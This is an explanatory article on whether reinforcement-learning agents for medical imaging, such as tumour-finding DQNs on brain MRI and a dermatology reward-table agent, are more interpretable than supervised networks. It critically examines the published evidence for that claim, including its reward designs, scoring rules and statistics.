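# Are reinforcement learning agents easier to interpret than supervised networks in medical imaging?

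## How the two kinds of system are trained, and what interpretability means

More than 75% of the 1,000-plus clinical artificial intelligence algorithms that the US Food and Drug Administration has cleared are for medical images, according to Radiology Business' *ACR pushes for better explainability of how AI algorithms work* (2025). Most deep-learning research in radiology concerns supervised networks, which are neural networks trained to reproduce the correct answers attached to example images. A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic whose results depend on adjustable numbers called weights, often millions of them. Much less research uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system tries actions and a training algorithm adjusts it to collect more reward. In *Reinforcement Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) counted PubMed papers year by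 year and found that RL still made up only a tiny part of machine-learning work on medical images.

Supervised networks are often called black boxes because even the people who built them often cannot say why they gave a particular answer. Some radiology researchers think reinforcement learning (RL) systems are easier to interpret, because people write the rewards and can watch each action. Stember and Shalu (2020), in *Deep reinforcement learning to detect brain lesions on MRI*, wrote that reward structures "provide the rationale for why an algorithm makes certain predictions". Whether they are right depends on how each kind of system learns its behaviour and on what counts as understanding it.

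### Supervised training

One example task is finding a tumour on a single slice of a brain MRI scan, a grid of 240 × 240 pixels, each stored as a number for brightness. For supervised training, an expert first gives every example image a label that marks the tumour, such as the coordinates of its centre. The network takes in the pixels and outputs its own pair of coordinates, and a formula called the loss measures how far apart the two pairs are. If the label is (150, 90) and the network outputs (120, 130), a squared-error loss is 30² + 40², or 2,500.

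The training program then calculates how a slight increase in each weight would change the loss. It adjusts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with other images, going through the whole collection many times. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network can analyse unlabelled scans. People choose the labels, the loss and the arrangement of the layers, but the training process sets the weights, and a single weight seldom means anything on its own.

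### Reinforcement learning on the same slice

In RL, the agent is the system that chooses actions. In imaging, it is usually a point or window moving over the scan. In a second paper, *Reinforcement learning using Deep Q networks and Q learning*, Stember and Shalu (2020) divided the 240 × 240 slice into blocks of 60 × 60 pixels, giving a grid of four rows and four columns. The agent always starts in the top-left block. Its state, or current situation, consists of the slice and the block it occupies. Its three possible actions are to stay still, move down one block or move right one block.

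The reward function is the rule, written by the designer, that assigns a number to each action in each situation during training. Stember and Shalu used four values:

| What the agent does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stays still outside the tumour | −2 |
| Moves to a block outside the tumour | −0.5 |
| Moves to a block that overlaps the tumour | +1 |
| Stays still on a block that overlaps the tumour | +1 |

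The training program computes these numbers using a mask, which is an outline of the tumour drawn by an expert. Both kinds of training therefore use expert annotation. The supervised network learns to reproduce the annotation directly, while the annotation affects the agent only through the rewards.

One run over one image is an episode, here 20 steps long. The policy is the rule the agent has learned for choosing an action in each situation. At the start of training it is close to random, and the aim of training is a policy that collects as much reward as possible over the whole episode. The sum that counts is the return:

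G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards at successive steps, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Stember and Shalu set it to 0.99. If the tumour lies wholly inside the block in the second row and third column, an agent that moves right, right and down and then stays there receives −0.5 twice and then +1 on each of the remaining 18 steps, for a return of about 15.2. An agent that never leaves the corner receives −2 on all 20 steps, for a return of about −36.4.

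Discounting keeps the sum finite in tasks with no fixed end, and it favours quick solutions. With γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17 (from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. An agent trained that way would have no basis for choosing its first move on the tumour board, because moving right and moving down both give a reward of −0.5 and the tumour is still several blocks away.

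### Q-values and the deep Q-network

An agent that looks ahead needs an estimate of what each action will lead to. This is the Q-value:

Q(s, a) = the expected return after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on

"Expected" means averaged over whatever is random in the policy or the surroundings. If the agent had correct Q-values for the best possible policy, it could compare the three Q-values at every block and take the action with the largest, without any planning.

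Nobody knows these values in advance, so the agent has to learn them from its own moves. The usual method, Q-learning, rests on a simple relation. An action is worth what it pays at once plus the discounted worth of the best action that can follow. After each move the training program computes a number on this pattern, the Bellman target:

r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

- r is the reward the agent has just received for taking action a in state s.
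- s′ is the state in which it has arrived.
- a′ stands for any action open to it there, and "max" picks the largest of their Q-values.
- γ is the discount factor again.

The target is partly a guess, because Q(s′, a′) is only the current estimate. But the target also contains one real reward, and over many moves information about the rewards spreads from the tumour to blocks further away.

A table could hold the estimates for one slice, since 16 blocks times three actions makes 48 Q-values. But the next patient's slice has different pixels, and therefore different states, which have no entries in the table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes the current view of the image and outputs one Q-value per action. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) introduced the design for video games, with the screen's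 pixels as input.

During training, the agent moves around the training images, usually taking the action with the highest Q-value but sometimes a random one, so that it also encounters the results of other actions. The program stores each move as a row (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay memory. Stember and Shalu kept up to 15,000 rows. At each update, the program draws a random batch of rows, 128 in their case, computes the Bellman target for each, and compares it with the network's current Q-value for the action taken. The gap between the two is the loss, and the program adjusts the weights to reduce it, using the same calculation as in supervised training.

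In an invented example, the agent stands one block to the left of the tumour and moves right, so r = +1. In the new state, the network outputs 9.0 for staying, 6.0 for moving down and 5.5 for moving right. The target is 1 + 0.99 × 9.0, or 9.91. If the network had output 7.0 for the agent's move, that output was 2.91 too low, and the update raises it.

Zhou, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning in medical imaging*, therefore describe the DQN loss as a regression problem, in which the network fits its outputs to target numbers, as the supervised network does with its coordinates. The two differ mainly in where the targets come from. Mnih and colleagues point out that supervised targets are fixed before learning begins, whereas a DQN's targets depend on the network's own weights and shift as it learns. The agent's behaviour also determines which examples it learns from next.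 To make training more stable, later versions compute the targets with a separate copy of the network. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) lists this copy as one of the method's three main components, along with the Q-network and the replay memory.

Q-values are predictions and can be wrong, which matters because they seem a natural thing to show a radiologist. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists overestimated action values first among the weaknesses that led to the DQN's successors. Hu and colleagues attribute the overestimation to the "max" in the target, where the same network picks the best next action and scores it, so an action whose score is too high by accident is more likely to be picked.

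The reward function is not used after training, since a new scan has no mask from which to compute it. At each step, the network outputs three Q-values and the agent takes the action with the largest, until the episode ends. The recorded sequence of positions, actions and Q-values is called the action trace. A supervised network that outputs coordinates in one pass produces no comparable record.

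### Understandable by construction, or explained afterwards

Interpretability is how well a person can understand why a system gives its outputs and predict what it will do on new inputs. Borra, Dey and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, use the word only for models that are transparent by design, and use "explainability" when a separate method interprets a complex network afterwards. Other writers treat the two words as synonyms. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argued that the term covers several different ideas. A model may be simple enough for a person to work through every calculation in a reasonable time, each of its parts may have a plain meaning even if the whole is large, or its training procedure may be well understood, for instance because someone has proved that it settles on a single solution. A model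 can have one of these properties without the others. Lipton added that a very long list of rules may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

A program that marks the largest region above a set brightness is understandable by design, because anyone can read the threshold and work out where the mark will fall. It would be a crude tumour detector, though, since contrast dye also brightens blood vessels. A deep network has no such readable rule, so people who want to understand it usually apply a second method after training. In radiology this is most often a saliency map, a heatmap of the parts of an image that most affect the network's output.

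*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues against relying on simplified explanations of black box models when the stakes are high. An explanation that matched the original model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation can also reproduce most of a model's predictions while misdescribing how the model reaches them. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data. A second model that uses race could reproduce most of these predictions, even though the first model does not use race.

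The property at issue is faithfulness, which is whether an explanation reflects what determined the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. They imagine a text classifier whose explanations highlight random meaningful words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. These highlights would help users make better decisions, because a sensible-looking one signals a correct answer, but they have nothing to do with how the classifier works. Expert approval therefore cannot establish that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also think perfect faithfulness is probably unattainable, and would rather ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model and given inputs.

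They apply the same standard to models that their designers call inherently interpretable, a claim that has to be tested. This matters for RL, where parts of the system are readable and parts are not. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers, calls a policy inherently understandable when its form can be read, as with a set of rules or a decision tree. It has a separate category for systems whose states, actions and rewards make sense to a person. The tumour board fits the second category fairly well, because a reader can follow the blocks, the three moves and the four rewards without training in computer science. Its policy does not fit the first, because it consists of the weights of a deep network. Much of the disagreement about RL in radiology is over how far readable states, actions and rewards can explain what an unreadable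 policy does.

### Four questions an explanation may answer

Radiologists have practical reasons to care about interpretability, since they remain accountable for their clinical judgments. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising physicians, compares an unexplained AI output to a pathology report that gives only a diagnosis and a percentage. It adds that a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail badly on patients who differ only slightly from those in its training data. In June 2025 the American Medical Association, in *AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools*, called for clinical AI whose outputs come with explanations that physicians can interpret and act on. It wants an independent third party, not the developer, to decide whether a tool is explainable, and it does not accept explainability as a substitute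 for clinical trials. The American College of Radiology, in its *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), advises that physicians should clearly understand how a model works, but the details it lists are mostly the model's inputs, outputs, intended use and limits, not its internal calculations.

These requests are not all for the same thing. Dana Smetherman, the College's chief executive, told Radiology Business that an algorithm's accuracy can change when a hospital buys a scanner from another vendor, or when a technologist reduces the slice thickness from 5 mm to 3 mm. Hers is a worry about future scans. Radiologists in the interview study *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* wanted to see where on the chest X-ray in front of them the software had found something suspicious, and some also wanted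 to know how it had got to its answer. An explanation of an imaging system may answer any of four questions:

1. What was the system trained to do?
2. What did it do on this scan?
3. What in this scan caused it to do that?
4. What will it do on a different scan?

Each question needs different evidence. For training, the evidence is the reward table for the agent on the tumour board, and the labels and loss for the supervised network. For conduct on this scan, it is the action trace. The question about causes concerns faithfulness, and answering it requires finding out which features of the image would have changed the output if they had been different. The question about other scans can be tested directly by measuring what researchers call simulatability, which is whether people given the explanation predict the system's outputs on unseen inputs better than they could without it. *Limitations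 of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses this idea to judge whether an explanation conveys anything useful to its recipient.

Suppose the agent moves right, right and down on a new slice and stays on the tumour. It may have responded to the tumour's bright rim. It may have learned that tumours in the training images were usually in that block, and gone there regardless of the pixels. Or it may have learned a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not the disease or anatomy of interest, such as a mark that one scanner leaves on its images. All three policies produce the same moves and earn the same reward on this slice, but they would send the agent to different blocks if the tumour were somewhere else.

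## The claim made for brain tumour MRI and the experiments behind it

Joseph Stember, a neuroradiologist at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York, and Hrithwik Shalu, who worked at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, first made their case for RL in a 2020 preprint. They repeated it in the journal version of the tumour-board study, which *BMC Medical Imaging* published in December 2022. They objected that supervised deep learning in radiology needs large numbers of images annotated by hand by experts, often fails on scans from a new hospital or scanner, and is a black box. In 2020 they believed that RL could solve all three problems. Their experiments mostly concern the need for annotated images, and they argue for interpretability in a few paragraphs around the results.

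### The argument

Stember and Shalu argue that patients and clinicians need to understand at least part of the reason for an algorithm's decisions in order to trust it, and that hospitals will not adopt such tools widely until they do. In their view, a supervised network does not meet this need, because the features it learns lie deep in a network that often has millions of weights. RL "lets the user guide training by specifying appropriate rewards", and they think this helps the user to see why a network works and how to improve it.

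Their example is the reward for standing still. They wanted the agent to start moving early in the episode, when it was probably far from the tumour, so they gave the largest penalty for staying still outside it. They wanted the agent to end up in the tumour, so staying still there earned the largest reward. They also wanted it to look around a little once there, so they gave moves inside the tumour a smaller positive reward. A radiologist could question any of these choices and suggest others.

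Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Clinicians need to understand at least part of why an AI system gives its outputs.
2. A supervised network's reasons lie hidden in its weights, which a person cannot read.
3. In RL, a person writes the reward for each kind of action in each kind of situation.
4. Training makes the agent act so as to collect as much of this reward as it can.
5. The rewards therefore provide the rationale for the agent's outputs.
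6. Because people can read the rewards, radiologists can build their own knowledge into them and see what to change when the agent does badly.
7. So RL agents are easier to interpret than supervised networks.

This list omits the action trace, although both of their tumour-finding agents produce one. A supporter could strengthen the argument by adding that a person can watch each move the agent makes on a new scan.

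The argument depends mostly on the step from premise 4 to premise 5. Training pushes every RL agent towards certain rewards, including one that has learned badly. The claim that those rewards are the reason for a particular output is about faithfulness, and it would have to hold on the scans the agent gets wrong as well as those it gets right. Premise 2 also needs care, because the agents in these studies contain deep networks of almost the same design as the supervised networks they are compared with.

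### Following a radiologist's gaze

For the 2020 study, Stember and Shalu randomly selected 100 slices from BraTS, a public collection of brain tumour MRI scans with hand-drawn tumour outlines. All the slices showed a glioblastoma, an aggressive brain cancer. They used 70 slices for training and 30 for testing.

A point that can go anywhere on a slice has tens of thousands of possible positions, so they restricted it. Stember had earlier looked at the slices in a simulated reading session while an eye tracker recorded where his gaze fell, and the agent could occupy only these gaze points. It started at the earliest one. At each step it could move forward to the next point in the recording, go back to the previous one or stay where it was. The network's input was the slice with the gaze points overlaid in translucent red and the agent's position marked by a translucent blue square, 11 pixels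 wide. The reward depended on the move and on whether the agent was in the tumour:

| | Stays still | Moves backward | Moves forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the tumour | +2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Outside the tumour | −4 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Training the agent took 300 episodes and about seven and a half minutes. For comparison, Stember and Shalu trained a supervised network on the same 70 slices. It had the same layers as the agent's network except for the last, which output two coordinates instead of three Q-values. Its training target was the centre of a box drawn around the tumour.

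On each test slice the agent took as many steps as there were gaze points, and it scored a hit if it finished inside the hand-drawn tumour outline. Averaged over repeated tests late in training, the agent hit 85% of the 30 tumours, or 25 to 26, while the supervised network hit about 7%, or two. The supervised network had begun to overfit before its tenth pass through the training images, meaning that it kept improving on those images while getting worse on others.

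The gaze points helped the agent a great deal. Stember and Shalu assumed that the radiologist had looked at the tumour at least once, and they note that an agent moving along his gaze was therefore certain to cross it. The agent only had to recognise when to stop, whereas the supervised network had to predict a position anywhere on the slice. A radiologist searching for a tumour probably looks at it more than once, so even a randomly chosen gaze point would land in the tumour much more often than a random pixel would. The preprint doesn't report how often the gaze points fell in the tumour, so it is hard to tell how much of the 85% came from what the agent had learned and how much from the gaze recording.

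### The tumour board

Stember and Shalu acknowledged in the 2022 paper that eye-tracking data seldom accompany medical images, so they used the 4 × 4 board instead. The agent now moved over the whole slice in blocks of 60 pixels, with the three actions, 20 steps and four reward values described earlier. They trained it for 90 episodes on 30 BraTS slices and tested it on 30 others, all from around the level of the lateral ventricles, two fluid-filled spaces near the middle of the brain. The agent averaged 70% on the test slices over the last 20 episodes, while a supervised network trained on the same 30 slices averaged 11%. When they swapped the training and test slices and retrained the agent, it scored 70% again.

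This time the agent had no gaze data, but the scoring favoured the agent. It scored a hit if its final block overlapped any part of the tumour, whereas the supervised network's point had to lie inside the tumour. A point a few pixels outside was a failure, even in a block that would have earned the agent a hit. For example, a tumour filling a square of 40 × 40 pixels covers less than 3% of the slice, and the network's point would have to fall within that area. The same tumour touches one, two or four blocks, depending on where it lies, so between 6% and 25% of the slice would count as a hit for the agent. The authors did not rescore the network's points by the block rule or report how often a fixed block, chosen without looking at the slice, would have succeeded.

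The paper's p-value, 5.9 × 10⁻⁴³, overstates the strength of the evidence. A p-value measures how likely a difference at least this large would be if the two systems were equally good. Thirty test slices are too few to support such a small value, which seems to come from treating repeated tests of the same slices as separate evidence. A single comparison of 21 hits out of 30 with 3 out of 30 gives a p-value of about 3 in a million by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples. That would still be strong evidence of a difference if the two systems had been judged by the same standard.

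RL may well have a real advantage when there are very few training images. The supervised network's accuracy stayed flat throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have improved it. But 30 images is far fewer than people normally use to train such networks, and the paper cites earlier work in which a supervised network reached about 92% with 700 training images. It concludes that supervised learning becomes accurate on this database somewhere between 30 and 700 images.

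The gaze-point agent's rewards, like those on the tumour board, came from hand-drawn masks, which were also used to score the results. Stember and Shalu needed fewer annotated images with RL, but they still needed some.

### Tumour or no tumour

Stember and Shalu (2021), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based image classification achieves perfect testing set accuracy*, moved from finding tumours to deciding whether a slice contains one. They used 60 BraTS slices, half of them normal and half with a high-grade glioma, the group of tumours that includes glioblastoma. They trained the agent on fifteen slices of each kind and tested it on the other fifteen of each. The agent had two actions, calling a slice normal or calling it tumour-containing, and received a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

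Classifying a slice takes only one yes-or-no decision, so the researchers added steps by having the agent answer five times in each training episode. After each answer, they tinted the slice red or green according to whether the answer was right. On test slices, the agent answered once, starting from a red tint. It classified all 30 correctly, while a supervised network with nearly the same architecture scored 57%, slightly better than guessing.

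This was their most accurate agent, and its reward function explains the least. It rewards the right class and penalises the wrong one, which is the same information a supervised network gets from labels. A radiologist who reads it learns only that the agent was trained to classify correctly. The radiologist also can't follow the agent's route across the image, because the whole action trace for a test slice is one answer and two Q-values.

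Two further studies used the same +1 and −1 rewards. *Deep reinforcement learning with automated label extraction from clinical reports* (Stember and Shalu, 2021) applied them to complete 3D brain scans. A language model extracted the labels from radiologists' written reports, so nobody had to label the scans by hand. The agent reached 92% accuracy on 61 test scans. The supervised network called every scan normal, which was right for 66% of them. *Deep reinforcement learning for fMRI prediction of Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Stember, Stember and colleagues, 2022) tested whether an agent could recognise autism from functional MRI, which records activity in different parts of the brain. The agent's accuracy on 100 test scans peaked at 64%. The supervised network gave every scan the same answer and scored 41%, but always naming the larger group would have scored 59%.

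Stember and Shalu (2020), in *Unsupervised deep clustering and reinforcement learning can accurately segment MRI brain tumors*, applied reinforcement learning to segmentation, the task of outlining the tumour. An unsupervised network proposed regions of each image, and a person chose the best one. They then trained an agent to decide whether a marker point belonged to the chosen region or to the rest of the image. They measured overlap with the correct outline by the Dice score, which runs from 0% for no overlap to 100% for a perfect match. The agent's method averaged 83% and a supervised network 16%. However, the marker was the centre of the tumour region in both the training and the test images, so "the chosen region" was always the right answer, and a network that gave it for every image would have made no mistakes. The 83% therefore mostly measures how good the proposed regions were.

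| Task | Training / test images | RL | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the tumour, using gaze points | 70 / 30 | 85% | about 7% |
| Find the tumour, on the 4 × 4 board | 30 / 30 | 70% | 11% |
| Outline the tumour (Dice score) | 10 / 10 | 83% | 16% |
| Tumour or normal, single slices | 30 / 30 | 100% | 57% |
| Tumour or normal, 3D scans | 90 / 61 | 92% | 66% |
| Autism or not, functional MRI | 100 / 100 | 64% (peak) | 41% |

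The supervised networks in the right-hand column had learned very little that carried over to new images. Hospitals would not use them, and a radiologist needs to know whether an RL agent is easier to understand than a supervised network that works.

### The evidence on interpretability

All the numbers in the table measure how often a system was right or how closely it matched an outline. The 2022 paper's support for interpretability is one sentence in the discussion, where Stember and Shalu write that RL can address the lack of insight into algorithms, "as evidenced by the reward structure" in one of their figures. The figure shows the agent in a few positions on the board, with the reward for each possible move. The same sentence appears in their October 2020 preprint, and the 2022 version adds no experiment to support it.

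The figure does show that a person can read the rewards, which is premise 3. But it records decisions the designers made before training, and it would look the same if the agent had learned nothing. The table of rewards is also identical for the roughly 21 test slices on which the agent found the tumour and the nine or so on which it did not, so it can't help a radiologist understand why the agent missed a tumour.

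Neither tumour-finding study tested whether anyone could explain or predict what the agent would do. The researchers could have run quite a small test, giving a few radiologists the reward table, asking them to mark the block where the agent would finish on each unseen slice, and comparing their answers with those of colleagues who had not seen the table. To test the claim that users can see how to adjust an agent, someone would have had to change a reward, predict the effect on the agent's behaviour and then retrain it, but neither paper reports such a test.

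In the 2022 paper, Stember and Shalu also tried two actor-critic methods, which are RL algorithms that train one component to choose actions and another to judge them. Neither learned as well as the DQN. The researchers suspect the cause was the order in which these methods sample the training images, since the methods could not draw on a mixed store of past moves as the DQN does. If so, the DQN learned better because of its training algorithm, and a person would not find that out by reading the rewards.

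Other parts of the design can explain some failures. In the paper's illustration of a miss, the agent has gone past the tumour and cannot return because it can move only down or right. Anyone who reads the list of actions can see this and that adding moves up and left, as the paper suggests, would let the agent return. The list does not explain why the agent went past the tumour in the first place.

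A later version of the classification study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Classification of Brain Tumors on MRI* (Stember and Shalu, 2022), came closer to examining the agent itself. It included class activation maps, a kind of saliency map, for both networks. The agent's maps highlighted the tumours, while the supervised network's maps had no clear focus. Stember and Shalu took this as showing how the agent learns to classify.

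Unlike the rewards, these maps can also be made for supervised networks, so using them on the agent does not show that RL is easier to interpret. The comparison is also confounded by accuracy, because the agent classified every test slice correctly while the supervised network, at 50% in this version, was guessing. A network that has not learned to recognise tumours would be unlikely to produce a map centred on them, however it was trained. A fairer comparison would use two networks of similar accuracy.

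### Later statements and outside assessments

Stember and Shalu described what they had shown differently from paper to paper. In the 2020 gaze-point preprint, they believed that RL could address the black box problem. By December of that year, in the segmentation study, they wrote that they had already "demonstrated" that it can provide intuition missing from supervised methods, although they had run no new test of interpretability since the preprint. In the 2021 classification preprint, they wrote more cautiously that RL could address "at least two" of the three problems, without saying which. In the 3D study of June 2021, they named only the burden of annotation and the number of images as key hindrances. They made the interpretability claim again in the 2022 journal paper.

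Stember and Shalu's most serious reservation about RL was its reliability. In *Deep Neuroevolution Squeezes More out of Small Neural Networks* (2021), they wrote that DQNs approach the best policy without settling on it. Accuracy rises and falls as training continues, so someone has to choose which version of the network to use, and they thought this limited clinical use. They turned to neuroevolution, which makes random changes to a network's weights and keeps those that improve its accuracy. The reservation also matters for the argument about rewards. The agent's behaviour changes during a training run but its reward function doesn't, so a hospital cannot tell which version to trust by reading the reward function.

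The authors also had a commercial interest in the method, and several of the preprints disclose a provisional patent. The cancer center's licensing page, *Deep Reinforcement Learning and Deep Neuroevolution* (MSK), advertises small training sets, easier transfer between hospitals and faster development, but does not list interpretability as a benefit.

Outside the group, Hu and colleagues discussed the gaze-point study in their review of the field and credited the approach with "some interpretability", but gave no reason. They also described the rewards wrongly, saying that the agent earned a positive reward for moving toward the tumour and a negative one for moving away. In the actual table, every move outside the tumour carries a penalty, even one toward it. The original preprint is itself unclear, because the caption to its reward figure describes moving forward from a point outside the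 tumour as "rewarded", while the table gives that move −0.5. One misreading is weak evidence, but it shows that specialists can misunderstand what an agent was trained to do even when its reward table has only six numbers.

The follow-up studies all come from Stember and his co-workers, so none is an independent replication. Hu and colleagues warn that RL agents in medical imaging may perform worse than published when other people follow the same steps, and that few authors release their code. The data statement in Stember and Shalu's journal paper gives the address of the BraTS database but no code or list of the 60 slices, so anyone repeating the tumour-board study would have to work out some details themselves.

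The published training rule is also inconsistent. According to the text, the agent made fewer random moves as training went on. But under the printed equation, the agent takes the best-known action with probability ε and a random one otherwise, so its moves would become more random as ε shrinks during training. Either way, the mix of learned and random moves would hardly have changed, because at the stated rate of 0.0001 per episode, ε would fall only from 0.7 to 0.691 over the 90 episodes.

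## What a written reward tells an observer

The case that a written reward makes an agent easier to interpret is strongest before training starts. A designer can print the whole reward function on one page, and a clinician can use simple arithmetic to work out which behaviour it favours, object to a number and ask for a different one. Nobody can review the weights of a trained network in this way.

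### Comparing possible runs

A reader of the tumour-board rewards can invent a few runs and add up what each would earn. Suppose the tumour fills the third and fourth blocks of the top row, so an agent starting in the top-left corner reaches it on its second move to the right. With γ = 0.99 and 20 steps, an agent that then stays there earns

−0.5 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99¹⁹ ≈ 16.7

The same calculation for some other runs gives:

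| Run | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Right, right, then stay | −0.5, then +1 nineteen times | 16.7 |
| Right, right, right, then stay | −0.5, then +1 nineteen times | 16.7 |
| Stay once, right, right, then stay | −2, −0.5, then +1 eighteen times | 13.7 |
| Right, right, down, then stay | −0.5, +1, −0.5, then −2 seventeen times | −30.5 |
| Stay in the corner throughout | −2 twenty times | −36.4 |

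This is mostly the order a radiologist would want. Going straight to the tumour scores better than waiting, and leaving it again scores nearly as badly as never looking. The tie between the first two runs is easier to overlook. It arises because moving to another block that overlaps the tumour earns the same +1 as staying, although Stember and Shalu wrote in a figure caption that they wanted the agent to stay in place once it was on the tumour. An observer can therefore see from the rewards, before any training, that the designers left the agent free to do either. In the gaze-point study, Stember and Shalu had given a larger reward for staying.

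A careful reader would also notice that the four rules cover standing still and moving to a new position, but not trying to move off the edge of the board. If the program counts that as a move outside the tumour, an agent can keep trying to leave the board at −0.5 a step and finish a completely unsuccessful episode with about −9.1. If the program counts it as standing still, the reward for the same behaviour is −2 a step.

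Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) turned this kind of comparison into a score in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. A person ranks some sample runs, a program ranks the same runs by their return, and the score measures how well the two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. Suppose a radiologist ranked the five runs above in the order shown, with no ties. The two rankings would agree on nine of the ten pairs, and the returns would tie on the tenth, giving a score of 9/√(10 × 9), or about 0.95.

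The researchers then asked 11 RL practitioners to choose between reward functions for a small test problem. The practitioners were 41% more successful at picking rewards that produced good agents when they had the score than when they had only the reward functions. The sample was small, but if specialists needed help to read a reward function, a radiologist probably would too.

Careful reading of a reward function can still catch mistakes. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight checks for reward functions and applied them to 19 publications on self-driving cars. One check is for rewards that encourage a particular behaviour when they should measure results, and at least 13 of the publications used them. One such reward penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian who was acting unpredictably.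 The tumour board's penalty for standing still is also of this kind, because it guides the search without measuring whether the agent found anything. Observers can only inspect a reward function fully if its designers publish all of it, and when Knox and colleagues tried to establish every detail of the reward for ten of the papers, they usually had to write to the authors.

Clinicians can find much to dispute in a medical reward. *Reinforcement learning for individualized lung cancer screening schedules* describes an agent that makes up to three decisions for each patient, choosing each time among an immediate diagnostic work-up, another CT scan in three months, another in a year, and an end to screening. Each sequence of decisions starts with 100 points. It loses 70 for a work-up on a patient without cancer, 60 for ending the screening of a patient who has cancer, 5 for a delayed diagnosis,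 and 10 for each test. A reader can see that the penalty for an unnecessary work-up is larger than the penalty for a missed cancer, and that the penalty for a delayed diagnosis is half the penalty for a test. Many doctors would question both choices, and could do so without knowing any machine learning.

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants, because designers choose the numbers with particular training situations in mind and can't foresee all the others.

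### Rewards set by dermatologists

Barata, Rotemberg and colleagues (2023), in *A reinforcement learning model for AI-based decision support in skin cancer*, tested a reward table written by clinicians. They first trained a supervised network on 10,015 magnified images of skin lesions to choose between seven diagnoses, including melanoma, basal cell carcinoma, a precancerous condition and several harmless ones such as ordinary moles. The network was weak on melanoma, the deadliest of the seven, and recognised only 61.4% of the melanomas in a set of 1,511 test images.

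Three dermatologists on the research team then agreed on a table of rewards and penalties, with a row for each true diagnosis and a column for each answer. The values depended on the type of cancer, since the researchers thought missing a melanoma should be penalized more than missing another skin cancer. They used the table to train a DQN whose seven actions were the seven diagnoses. Its input was the features and probabilities that the supervised network had already computed, not the image itself.

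The agent recognised 136 of the 171 melanomas (79.5%), compared with 105 for the supervised network. The supervised network had called most of the additional melanomas moles. The agent also recognised 87.1% of basal cell carcinomas, up from just under 80%. Average accuracy hardly changed, rising from 77.8% to 79.2%, but this average seems to give each of the seven diagnoses the same weight. The total number of misclassified images rose from 298 to 333. Since the agent made about 38 fewer mistakes on the two cancers, it must have made about 73 more on the other five diagnoses.

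A table that penalises missed melanomas heavily should produce this kind of exchange. Here is a small invented version:

| True diagnosis | Answer "melanoma" | Answer "mole" |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | +3 | −5 |
| Mole | −1 | +1 |

If a lesion has a 30% chance of being a melanoma and a 70% chance of being a mole, the expected reward for answering "melanoma" is 0.3 × 3 − 0.7 × 1, or 0.2. For "mole" it is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5, or −0.8. An agent that has learned these values will answer "melanoma", although "mole" is more likely to be correct. With the invented table, "melanoma" has the higher expected reward whenever its probability exceeds 20%. If every right answer earned +1 and every wrong one −1, the agent would answer "mole" for this lesion.

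The direction of the change in Barata and colleagues' results can therefore be attributed to the table with some confidence, but its size is harder to attribute because the agent also had extra layers and a second round of training. A cleaner test would train the same agent with equal rewards for every diagnosis. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) describes such experiments, called ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a reward and observe how the policy changes. Barata and colleagues did try other versions of their table, and report in one sentence that these made little difference or gave worse results. That is reassuring for a hospital, but it counts against the claim that clinicians can steer an agent by editing its rewards. How strongly it does so depends on which values the researchers changed, and by how much.

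The agent was also less sure of its answers. The median entropy of its predictions rose from 0.30 to 1.46 bits, where 0 means all the probability is on one diagnosis and about 2.8 means it is spread evenly over seven. MedUni Vienna, where part of the team works, credits the better performance partly to this drop in overconfidence. A reader could not easily have predicted the drop from the table, because entropy also depends on how the Q-values are converted into probabilities.

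Next, 89 dermatologists diagnosed test images in batches of ten, first on their own and then with the probabilities from one of the two models. They also chose whether to dismiss, monitor, treat locally or cut out each lesion.

| | No AI | With supervised network | With RL agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 68.0% | 75.3% | 79.9% |
| Melanomas recognised | 62.4% | 69.4% | 83.9% |
| Best management chosen, all lesions | 57.4% | 61.7% | 65.3% |
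| Best management chosen, melanomas | 70.1% | 73.4% | 86.4% |

The agent gave more useful advice, at least on this mix of lesions. Two in every ten images were melanomas, compared with about one in nine in the full test set, and the higher share favours a model tuned to find them. The dermatologists saw the agent's probabilities but not its reward table, so the experiment didn't test whether the table helped them understand the advice. Barata and colleagues suggest that explicit rewards would make clinicians more willing to accept such tools, but this remains to be tested.

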